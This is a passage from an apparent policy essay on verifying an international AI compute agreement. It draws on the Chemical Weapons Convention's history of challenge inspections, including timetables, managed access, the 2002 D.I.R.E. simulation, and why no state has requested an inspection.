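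Suppliers' records can outlast the data hall by years. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies, and they think that even a classified state programme probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Staeves and colleagues add contracts, payments and usage logs from developers that rent their machines, and access logs from firms that supplied the training data. This evidence is strongest when the supplier is in a third country, because the inspected state could order a domestic utility or chip maker to change its books, and inspectors might have no original to compare them with.

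The staff are even harder to account for. Scher and colleagues note that a data centre involves researchers, operators, ventilation technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might talk years later. But Baker and colleagues observe that whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain, and that interviews depend on how well people can lie. The draft would also let officials from a researcher's home state oversee interviews, to guard against misconduct, but an engineer from B's warehouse would hesitate to contradict B in front of B's officials.

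A right to enter the site doesn't automatically include a right to these records. Article X of the draft gives inspectors access to the suspected site, while Article V, on consolidating chips, provides for timely access to records. Since the records take the longest to remove, an agreement would work better if it let a challenge inspection team demand them directly, including from companies in other member states.

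### How long a prohibited run takes

Inspectors may also come too late to stop the run itself. On the draft's assumptions, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, so the completion time in days is

11,700 × (limit ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ number of chips.

The hall of 10,000 chips would finish in about 28 hours, or in nearly three days if it ran at 40% of peak speed in the more common number format.

The training limit has a larger effect. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI and found that four limit training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) to 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column of the table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think states could find a data centre of each size.

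| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 117 days | easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years | probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years | unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 3 years | 320 years | may become quite difficult below this size |

Under the lowest limit, an inspection of the 10,000-chip hall is very unlikely to prevent the first prohibited run, because A would have to notice the site and persuade the Council on the day the run began. The hall can complete about 300 runs a year, so B could have finished dozens by the time anyone became suspicious. If an inspection led to the removal of the chips, it could still prevent further runs, and B would also lose the hardware it needs to run a large model for many users.

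Timing is much less of a problem for inspectors when the training run is at the frontier. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 58 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips and 19 months in the 10,000-chip hall. Even a 24-day dispute over access could end before the larger cluster had finished. Interrupting the run would gain time for the other parties, but B could resume from a saved checkpoint if it kept the chips.

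A high limit on training gives inspectors months to act, but it allows everyone to build more capable models legally. Under the draft's low limit, inspectors would usually arrive after the training run had ended. They would then have to rely on the ban on undeclared clusters, which helps only if the chips are still there.

### Which clusters other states could find

Smaller clusters are harder for other states to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks ordinary. A site of 1,000 chips would typically use air-cooled chillers like those on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container, with outdoor units like those of an air-conditioned shop.

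The 10-megawatt figure rests on one open analysis, which used a program by Joshua Clymer to classify satellite images. The program recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence of where the detection limit lies. Koopmanschap and Barten say that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better, unpublished methods.

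The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think concealing 100,000 would be difficult. They use sales to set a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is a hundred times as many as the hall contains, so the sales figures cannot rule out a hidden site like it.

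Electricity records would still leave many sites to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. The records would also include smelters and other heavy users of electricity. Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres are large enough to hold 1,000 chips. With 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, the inspecting country could not check every site and would need a reason to pick a particular building.

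Under Scher and colleagues' plan for locating chips, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Each deadline falls shortly before a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the plan relies heavily on each government to search its own territory, using compulsory reporting and sales records, which would help little if B's government were hiding the cluster.

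B might also divide its chips among several buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one, and a state evading a ban to try this. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, and consider searching for secret data centres less reliable. Inspectors who found one building in such a network would see a thousand chips and might not learn about the others.

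A single cluster of about 1,000 chips is a harder case for inspectors than the hall. It could reach the draft's limit in 12 days, and satellites would probably not distinguish it from a supermarket. Under the same labour assumptions, 5 to 21 people working around the clock could remove it in a day. A would probably learn of the cluster only from someone who had worked there or sold the equipment, and would then have to get inspectors or exit monitors to the gate before the lorries left.

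## How the Chemical Weapons Convention gave up inspection anytime, anywhere

Negotiators have tried in the past to get inspectors into a suspected building before evidence could be removed. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons, grew out of a US draft that allowed inspections on 48 hours' notice. The text that 130 countries signed in January 1993 gives a suspected state about five days before it has to open the site. The United States itself backed away from its original demand for fast inspections.

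### An open invitation with exceptions

Vice-President George Bush presented the draft on 18 April 1984 to the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva where states negotiate arms control treaties. Under its approach to verification, which US officials called an "open invitation", any party could ask at any time to inspect another's government facilities, and the other could not refuse (Bernauer, 1990, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*). The case for this resembled A's problem with the warehouse. Satellites could not reveal a violation because a plant that makes chemical weapons looks much like an ordinary chemical plant, and only the two superpowers had good satellites anyway.

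The draft's supporters spoke of inspections "anytime, anywhere", but it had large exceptions. Article X removed the right to refuse an inspection, but only for government and military sites. Article XI covered all facilities, but let a state refuse. The Americans made this distinction because the Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". The government could agree to searches of its own buildings, but it could not sign away the rights of a private factory owner.

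Article X would have opened the entire Soviet chemical industry to inspection, because the state owned the factories. Most American plants would have come only under Article XI. In April 1986 the United States extended Article X to private facilities that supplied a government with goods or services. The Soviet Union still wanted it to cover every private plant, including plants American companies owned abroad.

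A Fact-Finding Panel of diplomats from five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, also had to approve inspections under Article X. Most other delegations, including Western ones, thought the panel was discriminatory, and some doubted that it was compatible with inspections that nobody could refuse.

The Soviet Union dismissed the American draft at once, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. A Soviet pamphlet in the Marxists Internet Archive called it a ploy to prevent any progress in the talks. The suspicion was plausible, because a government can safely propose inspections it would not want at home if it expects its rival to refuse.

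### Moscow agrees

On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister told the conference that his government accepted mandatory challenge inspections with no right of refusal. Two months later, delegations toured a Soviet chemical weapons base at Shikhany. Bernauer links the change to better relations between East and West. By 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on detailed procedures, based partly on their experience with a missile treaty, and the US representative called their positions on challenge inspections "identical".

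American and British officials now had to expect inspectors at their own bases. The British government had been staging trial challenge inspections at its own military and other government sites since the late 1980s, mainly to find ways to protect secrets. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, records the lessons that John Walker of the Foreign Office drew from these trials.

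The most important lesson was that a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. The host might cover a control panel, for example, or let a single inspector look in from the door. These techniques became managed access, and they weakened the argument that a state with military secrets had to keep inspectors out altogether.

But Walker added that access had to have limits and that the host needed to prepare the site carefully. Preparation takes time, which a guilty host can also use to remove evidence. An inspector at the gate cannot tell whether the staff inside are covering a secret radar or emptying a tank of nerve agent. The trials therefore gave governments reasons both to accept inspections and to ask for a slower timetable.

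Both sides also learned from the trials how to behave. Hosts who didn't know an answer did better to look it up than to guess. When hosts seemed too eager to help, though, inspectors suspected that they were being steered. In one mock inspection, the person playing the accuser's observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect, and the hosts confined him to a small room. He then called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential information. Other countries also ran rehearsals, and Spain reported on one to the Conference on Disarmament in June 1992.

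### The American retreat

On 15 July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan put forward a joint proposal on challenge inspections. It dropped the demand for unimpeded access and let the inspected state negotiate how much the inspectors would see. The United States worried most about exposing its secret military programmes, most of which had nothing to do with chemicals. Under the 1984 draft, a rival could have alleged that an aircraft plant was hiding nerve gas and then sent inspectors through it.

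Chemical companies feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets. Tucker notes that their most sensitive buildings are usually research laboratories and pilot plants, where a rival could learn about a new process just by seeing the equipment.

The Fourth Amendment also remained a problem. If the owner of a private site in the United States refuses entry, officials must obtain a criminal warrant that specifies the place and purpose of the search. If a site has three owners who all refuse, officials need three warrants. Most other countries have passed laws that make a warrant unnecessary. The American rule would matter for AI because one company may own a data centre's building, another the chips, and a third the model running on them.

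Australia presented a compromise text in March 1992. In June, the German chairman of the talks, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, released a complete draft, which the United States accepted a month later. After a last round of changes, the negotiators finished on 3 September 1992, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994).

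The negotiators kept much of the open invitation but gave up speed and unimpeded access. A party can request an inspection of any place, public or private, on another party's territory or under that party's control, and the other party has no right to refuse. There is no annual limit on such inspections.

### Requesting an inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. It has an Executive Council of 41 member states and a Technical Secretariat of inspectors and other staff under a Director-General. A state that suspects another of breaking the convention sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The requesting state must specify the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer it wants to send. It must also say which rule the other state may have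 broken and give the information behind its suspicion.

The convention sets no standard of proof for requesting a challenge inspection. Participants in Tucker's workshop thought that a state could request one with far less than conclusive evidence and without revealing its sources. The requesting state can also withhold the exact location until shortly before the Director-General has to pass it on.

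In *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, describes a graduated procedure in which states consult one another before they turn to an inspection. The steps range from private talks to a special session of the Council. But the convention says only that states "should" try to clarify their doubts first, which does not bind them. If one state asked another for clarification, waited the ten days allowed for a reply and then requested an inspection, the other could have 15 days' warning.

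The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Stopping it takes the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 out of 41. The accuser and the accused may not vote, so if both have seats, 39 members can vote. If nine of them support the inspection, abstain or miss the meeting, it goes ahead.

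The Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada, in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically. A government that wanted to shield an ally would have 12 hours to persuade 30 other governments to block the inspection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, any government with a seat on the Council could block it alone.

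### The timetable

Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the detailed timetable. The table shows the deadlines for an undeclared site, counted from when the inspectors reach the point of entry.

| Hours after arrival | Latest time for each step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The Director-General tells the inspected state where the site is |
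| 0 | The inspectors arrive and present their mandate |
| 12 | The inspected state starts recording the vehicles that leave |
| 24 | The inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The inspected state has brought the inspectors to the perimeter, where they start their own exit monitoring |
| 108 | The inspected state lets the inspectors inside the requested perimeter |
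| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |

The 108 hours consist of 36 hours to reach the perimeter and up to 72 hours of argument there about where it should run. With the minimum notice, the longest lawful delay between the warning and access is therefore

12 + 36 + 72 = 120 hours,

or five days. The inspection itself may last 84 hours, so the team could still be at work eight and a half days after the warning.

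In practice the delay could be longer. Twelve hours is the shortest permitted notice, and the convention sets no maximum time for the journey, requiring only that the team arrive in the minimum time possible. The suspected state may also learn of the request early. Tucker's participants thought it unrealistic to expect 41 governments to keep the request secret, and a guilty state would know which site it concerned even if nobody named the site.

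Declared sites usually have a faster timetable. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and enter after a briefing of at most three hours, which puts them inside within about 39 hours of a minimum notice. The delay is longest at undeclared sites, which routine inspectors never visit.

Asada hesitates to call five days too long. He cites an arms control expert who argues that traces of chemical weapons production are very hard to remove, since modern equipment can find them in a reaction vessel even after extensive washing. On this view, inspectors' access to the vessel matters most. The argument does not apply to AI, where five days would be enough to delete the files and remove the chips.

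### Watching the exits

The convention uses exit monitoring to counter sanitization, but the monitoring starts late. If the inspected state gets only the minimum notice, nobody has to record what leaves the site for the first 24 hours. For up to another 24 hours, the state may do the recording itself, with traffic logs, photographs or video. Asada calls this self-recording "utterly meaningless" if the state intends to hide a violation, and Tucker reports that the OPCW gives it no credibility.

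The inspectors may therefore not start watching the gates until 48 hours after the warning. Based on the earlier labour figures, B would need between 26 and 104 people working around the clock to empty a hall of 10,000 chips in that time.

Inspectors at the perimeter can photograph traffic and examine departing lorries under managed access, but they may not search people or private cars. During a trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a shift change. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and lorries carrying drums. At an AI site, an employee could carry the model out on a drive in a coat pocket, which inspectors would have no right to search.

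While they wait, inspectors may take samples of air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. At a chemical plant, these samples can provide evidence before inspectors go inside. An AI agreement could let inspectors do similar work at the perimeter, such as measuring heat from the cooling towers or putting a fast meter on the power line. These measurements would help only if the computers were still running.

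### Arguing about the perimeter

The requesting state draws the first perimeter, which must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the host objects, it must propose an alternative perimeter that contains the whole of the requested one and, as a rule, follows it closely. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's perimeter becomes final.

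The host therefore cannot shrink the area under inspection, and it must still give access within the original perimeter. But it may gain from enlarging the area, because a wider boundary keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings during the wait and gives a guilty host more places to hide things. B might draw a line around the whole industrial estate and move the servers from the warehouse to a garage two streets away, without its lorries having to pass the inspectors.

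An AI agreement could copy the rule and add a limit on how far the host may enlarge the site.

### Thirty inspectors and ten seats

In May 2002 the Monterey Institute's Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought 28 experts from eight countries to Washington to simulate a challenge inspection. No state had requested a real one in the five years since the convention took effect, and earlier trials had used teams of about ten people. The organisers wanted to see what would happen at a large chemical complex.

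In Tucker's account of the scenario, the United States suspects the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon (D.I.R.E.) of making chemical weapons at a state-owned complex of about 50 structures. The evidence is about as strong as A's. An American paediatrician has met a worker who told her that one plant was making "gas warfare agents", but she doesn't know his name. The United States also has an intercepted telephone call about a shortage of raw materials and infrared images of unusual activity at night.

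The United States delivers its request in The Hague on a Monday morning. The Council meets that afternoon and does not have the votes to stop the inspection. The Secretariat decides to send 30 inspectors, but only two airlines fly to D.I.R.E. from Amsterdam, and each has ten seats free per flight for the next five days. The Secretariat cannot charter a plane or borrow a military one in time, so it sends four people on Tuesday and the other 26 on Wednesday, on three flights, with the team's six tonnes of equipment.

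D.I.R.E. keeps the four inspectors at an airport hotel until the rest of the team has landed and its officials have examined the equipment. The inspectors reach the site at two o'clock on Thursday morning, 33 hours after the first four arrived and within the 36-hour limit.

By then the two sides have agreed on the perimeter, but D.I.R.E. still insists on the full 108 hours. The team waits outside the fence for another three days and gets in at five on Sunday morning, about six days after the United States made its request.

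D.I.R.E. has not missed any deadline for access. The convention requires access "as soon as possible" and within 108 hours, but a host can treat the full 108 hours as an entitlement. The US Defense Department also does so, although Tucker calls its view controversial. The United States had proposed the open invitation, but its military intended to use every hour of the delay. At trial inspections of American military sites, the staff also tended to make their opening briefings as uninformative as they could.

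The workshop advised sending an advance party with one person for each entrance and one extra. D.I.R.E.'s complex had four gates, so the party of four was one short. The participants also explained that the OPCW had no aircraft of its own because its member states had judged the cost excessive. Inspectors already stationed in the country, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, would not need the flights but would still need the right to leave their hotel.

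### Managed access inside the fence

Once inside, the inspectors in the scenario have 84 consecutive hours. D.I.R.E. has told all the workers to stay at home, supposedly to give the team more freedom, so the inspectors can interview only the manager. They also lose time when the manager cannot find the keys to several buildings.

On the third day they ask to see a research laboratory. D.I.R.E. says it does confidential work for the government and offers five of its 15 rooms, chosen at random by number. All five are empty. On the way out, the team leader notices a high-security area down a corridor and asks to see it, but his hosts say only the rooms already drawn are open to inspection.

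If one of the 15 rooms held a prohibited laboratory, a random draw of five had only a one in three chance of including it. Several workshop participants argued that the team should have insisted on walking past every open door before choosing. Random selection works better among similar units with the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. It might also suit a data hall. If B claimed that its 313 racks held ordinary servers but a third of them held AI chips, a team that opened ten at random would have about a 2% chance of missing all the AI racks.

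Other forms of managed access would do much more damage to an AI inspection. The convention lets a host remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and switch off data displays. Inspectors at a chemical plant lose little when the screens are off, because they can still examine the pipes and test what is in them. In B's warehouse, the screens and logs might be the only evidence of what the chips had computed.

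A host that restricts access must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it keeps from full view is unrelated to the alleged violation. It might partly remove a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. A look from the doorway could be enough to enforce a ban on undeclared AI clusters, but not a limit on training runs.

The inspectors' skills also limited what they could learn. Tucker reports that in 2002 the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, so how well a team could examine a hard disk depended on what its members already knew. The OPCW also employed few interpreters with a technical vocabulary. In a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard.

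Chemical sampling is slow as well. The Secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyse five to seven samples during a challenge inspection. Hosts may also ask for software that hides part of the result to protect trade secrets. At its strictest setting, the software reports only whether a listed chemical is present, without naming it. D.I.R.E. refuses to let the team sample some suspicious drums and offers waste water instead. The analysis finds no banned chemical in the waste water.

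### The report to the Council

The team writes a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base and a draft final report within 20 days of the inspection, on which the inspected state may comment. The team must also report how much access the state gave, so any obstruction goes on record. The team only establishes facts. The Executive Council then considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

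Giving the Council this role settled an old dispute. In the 1980s the United States opposed letting any international body vote on whether a state was complying, because it thought each government should judge threats to its own security. Most developing countries wanted the organisation to decide. Under the final text the Council reviews the case, but a government that distrusts the result can still act on its own intelligence.

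The workshop participants doubted that a team would ever find filled chemical shells. They thought a guilty government would keep inspectors out of the building where it stored them, since refusal would do it less harm than discovery. They expected inspectors to find indirect signs at best, a "whiff of cordite", and advised the accusing state to say from the outset that it was asking for clarification.

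The scenario ends without proof either way. The inspectors have had some access to every structure but still have questions about several. D.I.R.E.'s deputy foreign minister tells the Council that the request was abusive and demands that the United States pay his country's expenses and lost profits, plus punitive damages. The convention does not provide for punitive damages, but if the Council finds that a request was abusive, it must consider whether the accuser should bear some of the cost.

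## Why no state has asked for a chemical weapons challenge inspection

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so the five days for which a host can keep inspectors out have never mattered in practice. The Director-General confirmed this in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 28 years after the convention took effect. No member had used the convention's other emergency procedure either, an investigation of alleged use, which a state can request if it believes someone has attacked it with chemical weapons. Nothing published since appears to record either kind of request, although members made several serious accusations in 2026.

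### Iran and the Bolton speech

In 2000 the United States publicly alleged that Iran, a member of the convention, held several thousand tonnes of chemical agents, some of them already in weapons. Iran denied it, and the United States never asked for a challenge inspection. Cuba accused the United States of violating the convention at the Guantanamo Bay naval base and didn't ask for one either.

On 24 January 2002 John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that challenge inspections were a "flexible and indispensable tool" and warned violators not to be "smug" about escaping exposure. Brugger's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* reported soon afterwards that the US government was "actively considering" requests and already had "some candidates". Asked why there had been none so far, Bolton blamed the OPCW. He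 called it "a very troubled organization" and thought it risky to burden it before it had solved its management problems. He also said the United States had cleared up some doubts through private consultations and several visits at the invitation of the states concerned.

Bolton's explanation may have been sincere in 2002, but the OPCW got a new Director-General later that year, so the explanation cannot account for the lack of requests over the next two decades.

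### Syria

Syria gave other members much stronger grounds for a challenge inspection. It joined the convention in September 2013 to avert American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals at 26 locations. Inspectors could check only what Syria had told them about, and the attacks went on. On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Sheikhoun. Three days later the United States fired 59 missiles at the Shayrat air base, from which it believed the attack had been launched.

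Syria then invited the OPCW to visit the base. Russia and Iran pressed for the visit and proposed adding Russian members to the inspection team. Only four other countries on the Executive Council supported their plan, and 21 members voted to keep the existing teams. In June the White House announced that it had detected possible preparations for another attack, and a Pentagon spokesman named a particular aircraft shelter at Shayrat. No inspectors had been there, and the Century Foundation, an American think tank, found at the time that Western governments had little interest in sending any.

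American officials argued that the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which had investigated reported attacks in Syria since 2014, had no mandate to identify attackers. Western diplomats also feared for the inspectors' safety, since unknown attackers had bombed an OPCW team in 2014. Neither argument explains why Washington didn't use its right to request a challenge inspection, since that comes with a different mandate and the shelter was on a base under full government control.

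In April 2018 a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites and fired 76 missiles at one of them, the Barzah research centre. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017, on the Council's orders, and found no banned chemicals. But Syria had postponed the first visit, so the inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the original notice, and they did not see every area.

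Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the three governments should have demanded a challenge inspection of Barzah instead of firing missiles at it. They had enough intelligence to target the building, so they could have given its coordinates to the OPCW. China, Iran and Russia have claimed that a state must exhaust all consultations before it requests an inspection. Greengarden rejects this reading, partly because the negotiators changed the text from saying that states "shall" consult first to saying that they "should, whenever possible".

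By his count, 12 members of the Council had condemned Syria and supported the air strikes. If 11 of them had signed the request together, its opponents could not have gathered the 31 votes needed to block it.

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, its successor let inspectors look for what it had hidden. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites, and that the OPCW suspected about 100 sites beyond those Syria had declared. The new government counted more than 70 munitions, along with ingredients for sarin, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. It has since declared another production facility. For more than ten years, Syria had hidden the kind of sites that challenge inspections were designed for, and no other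 member requested an inspection. It is unclear how many of these sites foreign governments knew about at the time.

### Novichok

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed by the Soviet Union. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after accidental exposure. In August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill in Siberia, and laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok agent in samples taken from him. Britain blamed Russian intelligence for the first attack, and Navalny blamed it for the second.

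On 5 October 2021, 45 members sent Russia written questions about Navalny's poisoning. Russia replied with 235 pages attacking the questions and Navalny's colleagues, according to RFE/RL's *In Aftermath Of Navalny Poisoning, Chemical-Weapons Group Tiptoes Toward Unprecedented Step*. The 45 governments found the answer inadequate but did not request a challenge inspection.

A US official told RFE/RL that the treaty "wasn't designed" for assassination attempts. Its drafters were thinking of factories and stockpiles, which are hard to hide. A laboratory that makes a few grams of nerve agent is easy to clean, and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University thought Russia had had plenty of time to clean one. He called an inspection a "high-risk endeavor" unless Britain knew exactly where to take samples, and using that knowledge might expose its source.

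### Letters and national investigations in 2026

Members were still writing letters in 2026. On 5 March France and other members formally asked for clarification under Article IX, which also contains the right to a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In October Britain said in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* that Russia had highly likely poisoned Navalny again in 2024, with a toxin called epibatidine, and that its forces systematically used riot control agents in Ukraine.

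Ukraine investigated the battlefield attacks itself and published its findings in November. Britain then used the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* to ask the OPCW to identify those responsible. An inspection of a Russian depot would have added little. The convention lets states keep riot control agents for their police but forbids using them as a method of warfare, so inspectors could find the canisters without learning where the army meant to use them.

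Sudan also faces allegations of chemical weapons use. Britain has asked it to finish its own national investigation and share the results.

### Protecting sources and avoiding retaliation

Tucker thought the duty to back a request with information might explain why the United States never followed up its accusation against Iran, which rested on sensitive intelligence. This explanation doesn't fit Syria well. Greengarden points to thousands of phone videos of the attacks, and although a video doesn't show where an army stores its bombs, the three governments revealed which buildings they suspected when they bombed them. The suspects in the Navalny case weren't secret either, since the United States had already sanctioned several Russian institutes. For Novichok, only Koblentz's narrower worry remains, that inspectors would need to know which bench or drain to sample.

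A government may also hold back because the accused state could demand an inspection in return. Greengarden responds that several states could make the request together, so that no single one becomes the target, and that the Council would probably block Syria's counter-request as frivolous.

The voting rule makes the second answer doubtful. In the vote of April 2017 the Western position won 21 votes, ten fewer than it would have needed to block a Syrian request. The United States would have had to let inspectors into its bases, because the rule that stops Syria's allies from shielding Syria applies to American allies too. But there is little direct evidence that fear of such an inspection decided any of the cases. Bolton did not mention it in the interview that Brugger reported, and neither did the officials who discussed Shayrat and Navalny, though governments rarely admit to such worries.

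### A clean result

The best-documented reason is fear that inspectors would find nothing. John Hart, a chemical weapons expert at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, expected that a team at Shayrat would find no trace of chemical weapons and that the visit would become another point of dispute. Soldiers could have brought the chemicals from elsewhere, loaded them and left. Syria and Russia would then have presented the empty shelter as proof of innocence. Koblentz made the same argument about the Novichok laboratories.

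A simple calculation shows how high this sets the bar. Let p be the chance that inspectors find proof, G the value of proof to the accuser, L the harm from a clean result and C the cost of asking at all, such as an exposed source or a diplomatic quarrel. The accuser gains on average only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L + C, or

p > (L + C) ÷ (G + L).

If a clean result hurts the accuser as much as proof helps, and the request itself does a fifth as much harm, the accuser needs at least a 60% chance (1.2 ÷ 2) of finding proof to justify asking. Few governments could have been that confident of finding proof in a laboratory that Russia had had months to clean.

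Greengarden replies that a clean result doesn't exonerate anyone and that the accuser can ask again, since the convention sets no limit on requests. That is legally correct, but a second request would be harder to defend politically if the first inspection had found nothing. Still, fear of a clean result cannot fully explain why no state requested a challenge inspection at Barzah in Syria. Inspectors had already reported two clean results there, and the United States, Britain and France bombed the site anyway.

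### Diplomatic cost and cheaper tools

Bolton complained in 2002 that some members treated a request as an abuse of political power. Between states on reasonable terms, the insult of a request may well outweigh a modest suspicion, which probably helps explain the private consultations and invited visits. Fear of giving offence explains much less about Syria and Russia. Western governments had already put both under sanctions and had bombed Syria, so a request to The Hague would hardly have made relations worse.

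Members have also had other ways to investigate, which explains much of why none has requested a challenge inspection. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha 2021) describes how the OPCW and the United Nations set up special missions for Syria, first to establish whether chemical weapons had been used and later to identify who had used them. The OPCW has also run special operations in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. Members could start these without the formal accusation that a challenge inspection requires.

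The missions, however, investigated attacks, and they could establish that sarin had killed people in a town without finding the factory that made it. In April 2020 the OPCW blamed Assad's government for sarin attacks in 2017, long after it had supposedly given up its stockpile. Members called on Syria to declare the facilities involved, as al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) recounted. Syria didn't comply, and in 2021 they suspended some of its rights in the organisation, although they could have demanded a challenge inspection of a suspected facility at any point.

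Invited visits depend on the host's goodwill and can be slow even when the host is willing. In 2025 the new Syrian government was co-operating with the OPCW over undeclared items at a military base, but the two agreed to postpone a visit because security was not guaranteed. Inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

### Deterrence or disuse

Negotiators intended challenge inspections to deter violations as well as detect them, so defenders can argue that no state has needed to request one because the deterrent works. By 2021 members had destroyed 99% of the stockpiles they had declared, according to Bertha, and nobody has exposed a hidden programme on the scale of the Cold War arsenals. Hosts may have accepted the visits Bolton mentioned because they knew a formal demand could follow. A request to Assad or Moscow might also have ended in refusal, which Greengarden concedes would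 damage the whole system. On this view, governments kept challenge inspections for cases where they could succeed and used better-suited tools for assassinations and battlefield attacks.

The argument that the right to request a challenge inspection has failed rests mainly on Syria. The right was in force throughout the years when Assad kept and used undeclared weapons, so it did not deter him. When his opponents believed they knew where the weapons were, they launched missile strikes instead of requesting an inspection.

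The longer states go without requesting a challenge inspection, the harder it also tends to become to request one. Tucker warned in 2002 that the right would lose credibility if no state used it, and Bertha adds that expectations for the first inspection rise every year. In the calculation above, higher expectations raise L, the harm from a clean result, so the accuser must be even more certain.

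The OPCW and its members have neglected some of the preparations for a challenge inspection. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW which airport its inspectors should use, although the convention obliges them to. Another 107 had not provided a record of the radio frequencies that a team could use. The OPCW still did not have enough agreements to get aircraft at short notice, the problem that had delayed the team in Tucker's scenario 23 years earlier. It does train for challenge inspections, and 16 people attended its workshop on non-routine inspections in December 2024.

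The OPCW is now short of money too. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its $91 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues, and it planned to pause operations in December, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The missing US payments have added to the weakness that once made Bolton hold back.

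The absence of requests does not show whether the right to a challenge inspection deters violations or has fallen into disuse, but documents from inside a suspected programme could. If it deters violations, the documents should show officials cancelling or shrinking projects, or moving them to worse sites, because they feared a demand for access. If the right has fallen into disuse, the documents should hardly mention it. Such documents may be among the more than 100,000 pages on Assad's programme that the Syrian government says it has given the OPCW, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Records of the American consultations would also help if they showed whether hosts issued invitations before or after someone mentioned a challenge inspection.

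The evidence so far favours the pessimists on the point that matters most to an AI agreement. The right to request a challenge inspection, which no state used, neither prevented nor exposed violations by a determined government. Syria is an unusual case because its government was at war and had already accepted severe punishment, so its files could not prove that the right failed to restrain calmer states.

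### Would the same reasons hold between two AI powers?

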